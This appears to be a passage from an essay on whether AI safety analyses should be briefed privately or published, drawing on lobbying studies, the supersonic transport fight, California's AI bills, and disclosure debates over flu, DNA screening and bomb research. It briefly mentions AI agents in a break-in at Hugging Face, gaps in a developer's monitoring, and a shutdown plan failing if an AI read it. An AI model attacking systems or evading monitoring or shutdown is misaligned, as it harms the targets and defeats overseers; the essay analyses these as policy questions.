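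This experiment compared making research available with making it available and also explaining it to the person in charge. It didn't compare secret advice with public advice, because the trials of reminder letters were already available and the uninvited mayors could have looked them up. More than two-thirds of the uninvited municipalities weren't using this cheap, well-supported policy, which suggests that research often goes unused when nobody delivers it. That is a reason to brief officials as well as publish, but it doesn't support keeping the research from everyone else.

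Reminder letters are also cheap, and few people oppose them. A rule delaying a frontier model's release would cost a powerful company a lot of money, and an official convinced by the evidence might still not dare to adopt it. Hjort and colleagues couldn't rule out that mayors would have responded just as well to a recommendation without the evidence, or that they were simply learning that such letters existed. The invitation also came from a trusted association and researchers at famous universities, so part of the effect may have come from their status.

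Policy probably improved in the municipalities that changed it. The experiment didn't measure tax payments, so the case for improvement depends on the earlier trials, including one in Peru in which simple letters raised compliance by 10 per cent.

### A phone call before the proposal

American agencies usually make a rule by working out a proposal, publishing it, inviting written comments and then issuing a final version. Once the proposal is published, many agencies restrict private conversations about it or put summaries of them on the public file. They seldom do so while officials are still deciding what to propose.

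Yackee (2011), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied this early stage for 19 transport rules on subjects such as school buses and hazardous cargo. She chose rules for which the agency had begun by publishing questions, so that she could phone the people who replied. Of the 133 who took part in her survey, 126 answered whether they had also communicated privately with officials, and 49 said they had.

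Her team recorded whether each rule had moved towards more or less regulation by the time the agency published a proposal or gave up on the rule. Participants counted as successful if the rule had moved the way they wanted. The predicted chance of success was 58 per cent for people who had only commented in writing and 82 per cent for those who had also spoken or written to officials privately.

The difference is large, but it may partly reflect who chose to make contact. If a rule's opponents phone the agency more often than its supporters, and the agency then drops the rule for lack of money, the calls will seem to have worked. Yackee's analysis controlled for several other influences, including congressional involvement and the rule's complexity, but not for whether a participant wanted more regulation or less.

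Her results fit what officials need at that stage. People who made private contact were 52 per cent more likely than the others to share data and studies, and 62 per cent more likely to suggest wording for the rule. Only 31 per cent of them came from businesses, while 39 per cent were state and federal officials and the rest came from places such as public interest groups and universities. AI regulators may find it harder to hear from such a mixture because so much of the evidence is inside companies.

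Private contact seemed to matter most when people wanted to stop a rule. It raised the predicted chance of success by 41 percentage points among the seven rules that agencies withdrew, compared with 18 points among the 12 they finished. Yackee calls these figures suggestive because the groups were small. If they are right, private lobbying has its greatest effect where outsiders have the least to examine, because an agency that abandons a rule early may never publish a proposal. Haeder and Yackee also found intense but little-reported lobbying of the White House office that reviews regulations, and rules often changed substantially during its review.

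One remedy would be to make officials record these early conversations, though Yackee warns that this could discourage people from giving agencies information they need. She discusses a compromise suggested by scholars of government budgets: allow some privacy at the start and require openness later. An evaluator could follow it by talking privately to the officials drafting an AI rule, then publishing the analysis when the proposal appears.

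### When going public works in Brussels

The European Union has a different system, but researchers there have compared the two channels more directly. In *Lobbying strategies and success*, De Bruycker and Beyers (2018) studied 78 legislative proposals using news coverage and more than 200 interviews. They found that neither private contact nor public campaigning was more effective in general. Public campaigning worked when media debates showed support for the lobbyist's position and when the lobbyist was in a coalition with other groups.

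Publishing an AI safety analysis may not be enough to change policy. It has a good chance if the analysis proposes something popular and has allies ready to repeat it. If the proposal is an obscure technical standard, presenting it in a meeting with the people writing the law may work better.

*Lobbying across policy stages* similarly predicts that political pressure helps put a subject on the agenda, because the European Commission wants to know how much support it will have. Once the Commission starts writing the text, it needs expertise more. A published warning about AI might therefore persuade officials to act, and technical advice might then determine what they do.

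Private settings may also favour some groups over others. *When and why does business lose* examined the positions of more than a thousand organisations on 70 European laws proposed between 2008 and 2010. Businesses did worse than citizen groups overall, but they could protect their interests when there was little conflict or the elected parliament had a limited role. That fits the worry that companies do better when few people are watching, though an issue may also draw little attention because nobody else strongly objects.

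These studies count an organisation as successful if it got what it wanted, even when an industry group weakened a good safety rule or a citizen group won a useless one.

### The Garwin report

*The Supersonic Transport* (1974), by Primack and von Hippel, describes a fight over an American aircraft in which advice failed in private and then became part of a public campaign. Primack and von Hippel plainly admire the aircraft's opponents, so they may give the opponents too much credit.

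In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic airliner. He told Congress that the project could fail in three ways: the technology might prove too difficult, the aircraft might not pay for itself, or its sonic booms might disturb too many people. Six years later all three looked likely. Boeing had abandoned its original wing design, and the planned aircraft was now more than twice as heavy as the one Kennedy had proposed and would be much louder.

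When President Nixon took office in 1969, he ordered a review of the supersonic transport programme. A committee of senior officials received highly unfavourable findings from its working groups. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, also assembled a panel of outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin. Its confidential report recommended that the government end the contracts and withdraw its support. Nixon, the person best placed to act on this advice, saw the report but announced in September that the programme would go ahead.

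The White House tried to keep both reviews secret. According to *Toward an Open Advisory System*, Nixon told a news conference that some contributors had been assured of confidentiality. But Henry Reuss, a congressman who opposed the aircraft, got the committee's papers released before Congress voted on funding later that year. The papers made almost no difference to the vote. The programme's main supporters in the Senate came from Boeing's home state and controlled spending that other senators wanted, so few colleagues had reason to antagonize them.

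Secrecy also let officials misdescribe the advice they had received. The head of the programme claimed that, in the considered opinion of the government's scientific advisers, there was no evidence of significant environmental harm. DuBridge wrote in March 1969 that the government shouldn't subsidise the aircraft, but a year later he told a senator that he now shared the president's faith that industry would solve the aircraft's problems.

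DuBridge had mentioned the Garwin report in public, however, and several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. The report stayed secret, but he could still explain what was wrong with the aircraft. He described how the government had relaxed the specifications each time Boeing failed to meet them. He also pointed out that the aircraft would make 125 decibels of airport noise, when new subsonic jets had to stay below 108. Each extra 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, so the ratio was:

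10^((125 − 108) ÷ 10) = 10^1.7 ≈ 50

Garwin could therefore say that one supersonic airliner would be as loud as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Anyone could check this without seeing his report, and it became his most widely quoted remark.

Other critics never had access to anything secret. William Shurcliff, who helped run a physics laboratory in Massachusetts, co-founded a group against sonic booms in 1967 and ran it on evenings and weekends. His handbook on the aircraft sold more than 100,000 copies. When the government sent members of Congress a map of the contracts their states could expect, the economist George Eads prepared another map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received.

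In 1970 the House approved the funding by only 176 to 172. The Senate rejected it that December by 52 to 41, and Congress ended the programme the following March. An aide to a senator who supported the programme later said that they had pressed every colleague they could, but that trading votes doesn't work once the whole country is watching.

Other events helped the campaign. The environment became a major issue in the 1970 elections, the economy was weak, and the budget was tight. A senior environmental official had also broken with colleagues and testified about possible damage to the upper atmosphere. So nobody can say how many votes Garwin changed, but his secret report had changed nothing before he began speaking in public.

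Gary Soucie, head of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, had meanwhile sued for the report with another citizen. A trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the report belonged to the president. In April 1971 Chief Judge David Bazelon reversed that decision in *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr*. He ruled that the science adviser's office was an agency with its own duty to evaluate federal programmes, so freedom of information law applied to it. He left the lower court to decide whether any part of the report was exempt.

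The government released the report on 17 August, before the court could do so. Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971) printed a letter in which the new science adviser said he wanted to correct the impression that the government was hiding facts. He added that other reviews had supported the programme. Congress had ended the programme five months earlier, so the report came out too late to affect that decision. The ruling had a more lasting effect, because it gave other citizens a way to obtain the factual studies behind government decisions.

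Ending the programme was probably an improvement, though the public debate may have reached that decision partly because of weak arguments. Britain and France completed their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, but sold it only to their national airlines and never recovered its development cost. Critics of the American aircraft had worried a great deal about water vapour in the upper atmosphere, but by 1974 scientists thought that nitrogen oxides might be the more serious problem.

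### Private briefings on AI

Legislators have received many private briefings about AI, but it is hard to find one that demonstrably changed a law. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, held nine closed forums at which senators heard from company executives, researchers and campaigners. The following May he and three colleagues published a plan that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI. The plan was not binding, and Congress passed no general law on frontier AI that year. Some senators may have learned a great deal from the forums, and a few may later have voted differently as a result, but outsiders cannot show that this happened.

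ControlAI, a British campaign group, briefed members of parliament and asked them to support a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had done so. Their public support is better evidence that the briefings had some effect than a campaigner's own account of a good meeting, though members who agreed to a briefing may already have been sympathetic. Signing the statement also shows only attention to the issue, though it could make a law more likely.

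### California tries twice

California offers a better record, because it published successive versions of its bills. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic published a letter asking for changes, and Wiener accepted several of them, including one that narrowed the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. The letter clearly affected the bill, although Anthropic's standing as a developer presumably helped. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so the changes never became law.

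Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier AI. They published a draft in March 2025, invited comments for three weeks and issued a final report in June. Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. In July he expanded it and said the additions drew on the report. Newsom signed it in September.

The table shows which subjects each document covered.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 before the draft report | Experts' report | SB 53 as signed |
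|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public information about safety practices | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks by outsiders | Yes | No | Yes | Not required |

The report is most likely to have influenced the subjects in the second and third rows, because Wiener added them only after it came out. Both had been in the bill that Newsom vetoed, so Wiener didn't need to get the ideas from the report. But it may have shown him what the governor could accept and given the governor a reason to accept it. The protection for whistleblowers was in SB 53 before the draft report appeared, so it can't have come from the report.

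The last row shows the limits of the report's influence. The experts favoured outside assessments, and a version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The report's advice on all four subjects was equally public, so publication can't explain why one recommendation failed. Developers may have objected more strongly to audits, or legislators may have doubted that enough qualified auditors existed.

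Changes in the law are much harder to trace to the public comments on the draft. The experts did revise their report, noting in the final version that evidence for some severe risks had grown since March. But many comments overlapped, new research was appearing every week, and companies and campaigners were also talking to legislators directly.

California changed its policy, but whether the new law is better than SB 1047 would have been depends on how much outsiders can achieve with the information it requires companies to disclose. SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. That requirement might have prevented more harm, or it might have led to years of argument about what counted as reasonable.

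### Reading successive drafts

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI went through three public drafts before the final version of July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, and about a thousand people and organisations could comment. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most advanced models would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider. The final code requires developers to assess four specified risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

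The drafts show when the list changed, but not who persuaded the people drafting the code. All participants could submit written comments, but model developers also attended separate workshops with the drafters. Some civil society groups protested that the drafts were getting weaker. The developers' private access may have outweighed public criticism, or the drafters may have decided that discrimination belonged under other laws.

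People also disagree about whether the shorter list was an improvement, and comparing drafts can't settle this. The shorter list lets safety staff concentrate on dangers that few other rules cover, but a company may now spend less effort looking for discrimination.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024. After receiving comments, it issued a second draft in January 2025. The new version had more specific advice on cyber attacks and on chemical and biological misuse, and more material on companies that supply or adapt models. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. Defenders of openly released models had pressed for this, because a model can seem dangerous if no one compares it with existing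 tools such as search engines.

The public comments probably made the document more useful, since readers pointed out gaps and NIST filled some of them. But the guidance was voluntary, so a developer could ignore both drafts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The public reports on the Hugging Face break-in may have had a much quicker effect. METR and Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August 2026. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the incident, and on 29 September six technology companies signed the White House accord.

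An inquiry gathers information and may end without a new rule. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it isn't clearly a policy outcome either. The contracts some developers later signed with evaluators are closer to being one, because they can bind a company to provide access. But the break-in alone might have led to those contracts.

The August reports couldn't have prompted the investigation of several AI developers by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, after the reports came out, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The reports could still have made it broader or more urgent.

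In another incident, OpenAI learned in August that a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had been breached, and it reported this to the Australian government on 10 September. Officials therefore received a warning that could have helped them check and protect their systems at least ten days after OpenAI learned of the breach. No change in Australian law is known to have resulted from the report itself.

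Publication may not be the reason the Hugging Face incident led to an inquiry and an accord while the privately reported Australian incident led to neither. The Hugging Face incident involved hundreds of agents attacking another AI company, and it happened in the United States, where most frontier developers are based. American politicians would probably have paid more attention to it even if both incidents had become public on the same day. Private notice may also have helped Australian officials repair the portal, which was the most urgent task and needed no change in the law.

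## How much security requires withholding

Telling officials privately made sense for the Australian portal because they could repair it, while a public description might have let someone else in before they did. If nobody can repair a weakness, a warning helps defenders much less, and a public one may still help attackers. How much an author should withhold therefore depends heavily on what defenders could do with the information.

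People in AI began arguing in earnest about how much to withhold in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Other researchers published similar models, borrowing arguments from computer security that attackers would build their own models regardless and that defenders needed something to study. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) replied in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that arguments that work for software may fail elsewhere, and they set out what to check in any field.

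### Attackers and defenders

Publication helps attackers only if they wouldn't have got the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. It helps defenders only if they didn't already know, a remedy exists, and the remedy reaches enough people in time. Shevlane and Dafoe explain this in words, but a simple inequality captures most of it. An author who cares only about preventing misuse should publish if:

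*b*(1 − *p*) < *a*(1 − *s*)

Here *a* is the chance that attackers obtain and use the knowledge if she stays silent, and *b* is the chance if she publishes. Defences stop a share *s* of the harm if she stays silent and a share *p* if she publishes. The table shows two cases with invented numbers.

| | Software flaw | Biological hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers use it if she is silent (*a*) | 40% | 2% |
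| Chance that they use it if she publishes (*b*) | 90% | 20% |
| Share of harm stopped if she is silent (*s*) | 10% | 5% |
| Share of harm stopped if she publishes (*p*) | 80% | 15% |
| Expected harm if she is silent, as a share of the worst case | 36% | 1.9% |
| Expected harm if she publishes | 18% | 17% |

Publishing halves the expected harm from the software flaw, because attackers had a fair chance of finding it anyway and most users install the fix. It makes the expected harm from the biological hazard about nine times as large. The 15 per cent in that column comes from assuming a 30 per cent chance that someone develops a remedy, and that the remedy reaches half of the people who need it in time. Publishing the biological hazard would be safer than withholding it only if defences stopped more than 90 per cent of the harm.

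Publication does little for attackers who could have made the discovery themselves or who can't understand it. It most helps those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". An author can partly choose who benefits by choosing what to publish. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves, computer code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps anyone who couldn't afford to train one.

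Authors often defend a risky publication by saying somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten groups could each publish because they expect the others to, a problem similar to the unilateralist's curse.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to do less for security in AI than in software, because AI can exploit human habits that are hard to change. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People will go on recognising each other by voice, whereas a flaw in software can be corrected. Software might detect fake voices, but it would have to run on ordinary calls, where it would raise false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of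 cases. Their analysis left out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, so a result against publishing doesn't settle whether to publish.

Since 2020, developers have had an alternative to either releasing a model or hiding it. OpenAI let people use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an online service without being able to download it. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's later thesis based on 42 interviews, examines this arrangement and the earlier staged release of GPT-2. Staged release depended on other researchers' cooperation, but two master's students soon published their own version of GPT-2.

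AI models have also become good at finding software flaws. This raises *a*, since an attacker with such a model may find a flaw even if its discoverer keeps it secret. It may also raise *s*, because defenders have the same models. More people now measure the danger of a release against what attackers could already do, a comparison that NIST's revised guidance emphasised.

Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly discussing research and models. A safety analysis usually helps an attacker less than these do, and one that describes a gap in a single company's monitor is more like a report of a software flaw than a newly trained model.

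### Deadlines for software companies

The software column assumed that a repair was ready when the author published. If she publishes at once, and attackers reach half the systems before the repair does, the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if she stays silent. Most researchers therefore tell the company first and set a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles many such reports, normally waits 45 days before it publishes. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days.

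Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosing a software flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1 per cent chance each day of patching any given flaw would take 69 days to patch half of its flaws, while one with a 2.5 per cent chance would take 27.

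Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software research, replotted data from the study and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. But simply comparing repair times for public and private flaws can mislead. If researchers publish mainly when a company has been slow, public flaws will have taken longer to repair even if publicity helped.

Faster repairs don't prove that users are safer. The 2004 working paper *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, found that companies responded quickly to immediate disclosure, but attacks also became more frequent. A disclosure deadline is meant to get the quick response without the extra attacks.

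In 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, the affected product and the disclosure deadline, but no details of the flaw itself. An AI evaluator could do the same. Customers would then know that a developer had an open problem and when to ask about it, though attackers would also know where to look. Customers would learn more than the public did about the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring while those gaps were open.

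A deadline is much less useful when a repair spreads slowly. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had found no simple remedy except giving up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks in each building by hand. If a company runs an AI model on its own computers, it can repair a fault for everyone at once. But if thousands of people have downloaded the model, the repair has to reach each copy separately, as it did with the locks.

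### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had shown in laboratory animals that the virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. Scientists hadn't known whether this was possible, so health officials had good reason to want the result.

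The board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. According to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, selected scientists would have received the full papers. *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board had heard from experts on influenza and public health and judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits of the research. The government endorsed the advice.

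In February 2012 the World Health Organization held its own meeting, where the two teams presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the WHO then advised full publication. Both teams revised their papers, and the board met again in private at the end of March. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

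NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons for supporting publication. They no longer thought the papers would help anyone do harm in the near term, and they thought the results could improve the monitoring of flu in animals. They also worried that if the papers were redacted, other countries might resent the United States for withholding information that could protect them, and stop cooperating.

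The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper did give enough information for misuse. They also expected less benefit, because existing surveillance was too weak to catch a dangerous strain before it spread. The two sides therefore disagreed about both *b* and *p* in the inequality. All 18 members could read the complete papers and ask the researchers questions, yet they couldn't agree on whether the details were dangerous. An AI developer that leaves such a judgement to one editor relies on an opinion that other experts might well not share.

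The board's first plan also had a practical problem, because no system existed for giving the details to people who needed them. In March the members, even the dissenters, still described such a system as a critical need. Until one existed, cutting the details would keep them from vaccine researchers as well as attackers.

In April the government accepted the new advice, as Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. Both papers appeared within about two months. Nobody seems to have misused them since, but this is weak evidence that the majority was right. Even if the chance of misuse were 1 per cent a year, there would be an 87 per cent chance of none in 14 years.

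### A gap in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous requests. In October 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz was working with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein designer David Baker on a case study for a workshop. They found that AI design tools could produce versions of harmful proteins that the software missed. The Tech (2025) reports that the biosecurity lead of the National Security Council came to the workshop and told them they probably didn't want to distribute the paper.

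Horvitz's *When AI Meets Biology*, published by Microsoft, describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to find weaknesses in biosecurity screening software and improve it. The team published a preprint in December 2024, according to Microsoft Research's list of the project's publications, and a paper in *Science* in October 2025.

By then the improved software was in wide use, but the team's data and code could still have helped someone look for gaps. Horvitz and his colleagues consulted government agencies and biosecurity groups. Some wanted everything public so that others could repeat the work, and some wanted restraint. The team settled on managed access, which the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) now runs. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the material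 for. A committee of experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of secrecy. More hazardous material is kept in a higher tier, and IBBIS can declassify it when the danger has passed. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme going.

This system was much like the one the flu board had wanted. Its drawback, as usual with managed access, is that critics may not be able to publish their evidence.

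Confidentiality was relatively easy here because only a few groups make the screening software, so the team could warn nearly all of them without telling very many people. However, the claim that the repairs spread around the world is Microsoft's own, and screening protects nobody if a supplier doesn't use it. In July 2026 several of the same researchers published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), so they evidently didn't think the repairs had fully solved the problem.

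Baker had meanwhile argued publicly for openness. In January 2024, while the screening project was still confidential, Baker and Church (2024) wrote in *Protein design meets biosecurity* that funders, publishers and policymakers should discourage scientists from using biosecurity "as an excuse to not share new methods". This was consistent with keeping the project confidential, because Baker and Church wanted the main safeguard to be at DNA synthesis, with every order screened and recorded. If that safeguard works, researchers can share their design methods more freely, but because they are then relying on it, they should keep any gap in it quiet until someone has closed it.

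### An article about the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had pieced the idea together from published sources and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the argument about nuclear weapons. The government sued to stop publication. Under the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" doctrine, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it.

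In March 1979 a federal judge blocked The Progressive, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. He feared it might help another country get the bomb sooner, though he didn't believe it would let anyone build one at home. In September a newspaper in the same city printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

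Defenders had nothing to gain from the technical content. Shevlane and Dafoe make this point about nuclear research in general, noting that plans for the equipment don't help anyone build a better shelter. But attackers probably gained little either. To use the idea, a country needed skilled scientists, rare materials and a working atomic bomb, and a country with all three could probably have come up with the idea itself. The main argument for publishing was therefore its value to public debate, which the inequality leaves out. The judge had to weigh that value against a small chance of enormous harm, and it isn't obvious that he was wrong, given what he knew in March.

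The lawsuit itself probably did some damage, because the government signaled to every reader that Morland was roughly right. This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, which worked for the Department of Energy, gave the defendants technical advice. They write in *Born Secret* that their employers seemed somewhat disappointed but never pressed them to stop. An engineer at an AI company who helped its critics in court probably could not count on the same treatment.

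### Ninety per cent fewer secrets

Nine years before that case, a task force of the Defense Science Board (1970) made the estimate mentioned earlier, that the Pentagon could cut its classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 per cent. Its members included Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb. They gave no calculation, so the figure is an informed opinion.

The estimate depended partly on how long secrets last. The task force thought that even tightly held information would stay secret for only about five years on average, and that on vital matters the department shouldn't count on more than one year. Britain and China had both developed hydrogen weapons without much delay, despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. Secrecy might even be better at keeping information from allies than from adversaries, because allies don't steal it. It also slowed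 American progress. The task force believed that the country's lead in computers and microwave electronics had grown after the government released its wartime research in 1946.

The task force wanted to achieve the 90 per cent reduction by shortening secrecy as well as limiting it, so the figure does not mean that nine secrets in ten had never been worth keeping, as people sometimes imply. Much top-secret technical material then took 12 years to become public. Suppose a department classifies the same number of documents every year and keeps each one secret for 12 years. If it kept them secret for only three, the number secret at any one time would eventually fall by three-quarters. If it also classified only 40 per cent as many, that number would fall to a tenth of the original, even though four documents in ten had deserved some secrecy.

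William Florence, a retired Air Force official who had worked on classification, went further. He thought that 99 per cent of the Defense Department's classified documents didn't meet the official test, according to Unredacted's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013). This was also one man's opinion, but Time's *The U.S. Mania for Classification* gives examples that are hard to defend, including a modern bow and arrow and a naval report on shark attacks.

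Officials also kept reports secret for reasons unrelated to security. *Unredacted* quotes a 1976 Central Intelligence Agency study, which found that some of the agency's offices classified reports at the highest level to give them more status. One office routinely added material from a specially restricted category to use a faster printing press. An AI company's report may well impress an official more if it is marked "confidential" than if it is published on a website.

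The task force would have kept secret the detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques for weapons about to enter production, along with military plans, intelligence sources and international negotiations. It also thought it essential to restrict information about major weaknesses until they were repaired, but warned that the restriction mustn't stop people from recognising or dealing with them. For most other technical information, it wanted officials to justify each secret in writing and set a date for its release, usually within one to five years.

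Those last two rules would suit AI companies well. The advice to keep research open and protect only the later stages is harder for them to apply. A hostile country in 1970 needed years and factories to turn a published idea into a weapon, whereas a rival AI developer with enough chips might use a new training method within weeks. McCandlish's argument for cutting METR's evidence about Anthropic's speedup depends on this difference.

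### What reports on dangerous abilities leave out

Developers and government institutes now test whether AI models could help people make biological weapons or break into computers. Their reports commonly leave out four kinds of material.

| What they withhold | Main reason | Can a reader still judge the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Developers could train models on them, and some contain hazardous information | Mostly, if independent experts have checked the questions |
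| Ways around a model's safeguards | An attacker could copy them | Mostly, if the report gives the success rate and the effort involved |
| Detailed grading rules | They may reveal what a workable plan contains | Only in part, because a high score may not mean real danger |
| Results of particular tests | They may be classified, or show where a model is most useful to an attacker | Hardly at all |

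A reader can learn a lot from the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 even though not all of its 322 questions were published. The paper reports that specialists scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. A reader can conclude that the model knew more than the specialists about whatever the questions covered. Even the full set of questions wouldn't have shown whether that knowledge helps a novice in a laboratory, which the trial with 153 novices tested.

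When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a trial in which small groups of people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and people who also had the model scored 63 per cent. The company withheld the plans and the full grading rules. Outsiders could see that the groups were small and the difference was large, but they could not tell whether a plan that scored 63 per cent would have worked.

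That mattered less than it might have, because Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out a serious danger and added stronger safeguards. If it was wrong, it mostly wasted money. If it had used the same trial to argue that the model was safe, a mistake in the grading rules could have exposed the public to harm. Readers should therefore expect more evidence from a developer that says its model is safe than from one that says its model may be dangerous.

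Anthropic published almost nothing about testing its models for nuclear weapons risks. Specialists at the US Department of Energy ran the tests, but Anthropic's report didn't give the results. Readers have to take the conclusion on trust, and Anthropic largely does too, because it received only general measures and guidance.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that AI models completed apprentice-level cyber security tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It published the trend without the tasks. The trend is probably enough for a legislator who wants to know whether the danger is growing, but not for a critic who suspects that the tasks are unlike real attacks.

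Other groups withhold much less. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, comes with a database of 1,196 models released after September 2024. Epoch AI removed the information about safeguards from the public copy and offers it to people with a legitimate interest. A list of powerful biological models that lack safeguards could help someone choose one to misuse. The rest of the database is open, so anyone can check which models Epoch AI included and how it classified them.

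### How much policy argument needs secrets

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the argument about AI policy depends on sensitive material, but the documents in earlier sections give a rough idea. The Californian experts' report, SB 53, the European code of practice, the NIST guidance and *AI 2040* all proposed or set rules. All five appeared in full, and none needed to explain how to carry out an attack. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the review of OpenAI's monitoring and METR's November study of Anthropic all assessed particular companies' systems, and all three had significant cuts.

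The White House framework for reviewing models is an exception, since it is a policy document that officials kept entirely secret. De Mooy's comparison with export controls suggests that officials could have published at least the criteria for deciding which models to review.

These nine documents aren't a fair sample, because an argument that circulated only in secret would be unlikely to appear in the list. Even so, most proposals about who should inspect AI companies, what they should report and what penalties they should face probably need no hazardous detail. If the Defense Science Board was even roughly right about weapons research, arguments about regulation probably don't need more secrecy than that. Emergency plans may need to be secret, because a government's plan for shutting down a dangerous AI system could fail if the system or its operators had read it. The task force also thought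 high-level planning needed strict protection.

A small secret part can still decide whether an argument succeeds. Suppose the case for delaying a model's release depends on ten premises all being true. Nine are public, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true, and the tenth is a secret test result with a 60 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are true is 0.99⁹ × 0.6, or about 55 per cent. Public critics could raise that only to 60 per cent, even if they made the other nine certain, while a trusted reviewer who confirmed the secret result would raise it to 91 per cent.

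## Who decides what is cut from a published report

If one secret test result can settle an argument, whoever decides to keep it secret has a lot of power over the argument. In AI, the developer the report is about usually makes that decision, and it may want to hide embarrassing findings as well as dangerous ones.

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 findings inside a company, 20 of them unfavourable. An honest company cuts only hazardous or commercially secret material, which removes 30 per cent of the unfavourable findings and 30 per cent of the rest. The public reads 70 findings, 14 of them unfavourable, so the proportion is still one in five. A less honest company also cuts findings to protect its reputation, removing 80 per cent of the unfavourable ones in total. The public then reads 60 findings, all of them true, but only 4, or one in 15, are unfavourable. Even if the evaluator marks every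 cut, readers will see 40 cuts instead of 30, which doesn't prove that the company was protecting its reputation.

### What the laws let a company cut

California's SB 53 places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments, including any role outside evaluators played. They send summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, and reports of serious incidents, only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't get either through a records request.

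A developer may cut what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It has to describe and justify each cut, as far as it can without defeating the cut's purpose, and keep the uncut text for five years. Avoiding embarrassment isn't an accepted reason, but nobody has the job of comparing the published and uncut versions. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation and could presumably demand the uncut text in an investigation, but would first need some reason to suspect an improper cut.

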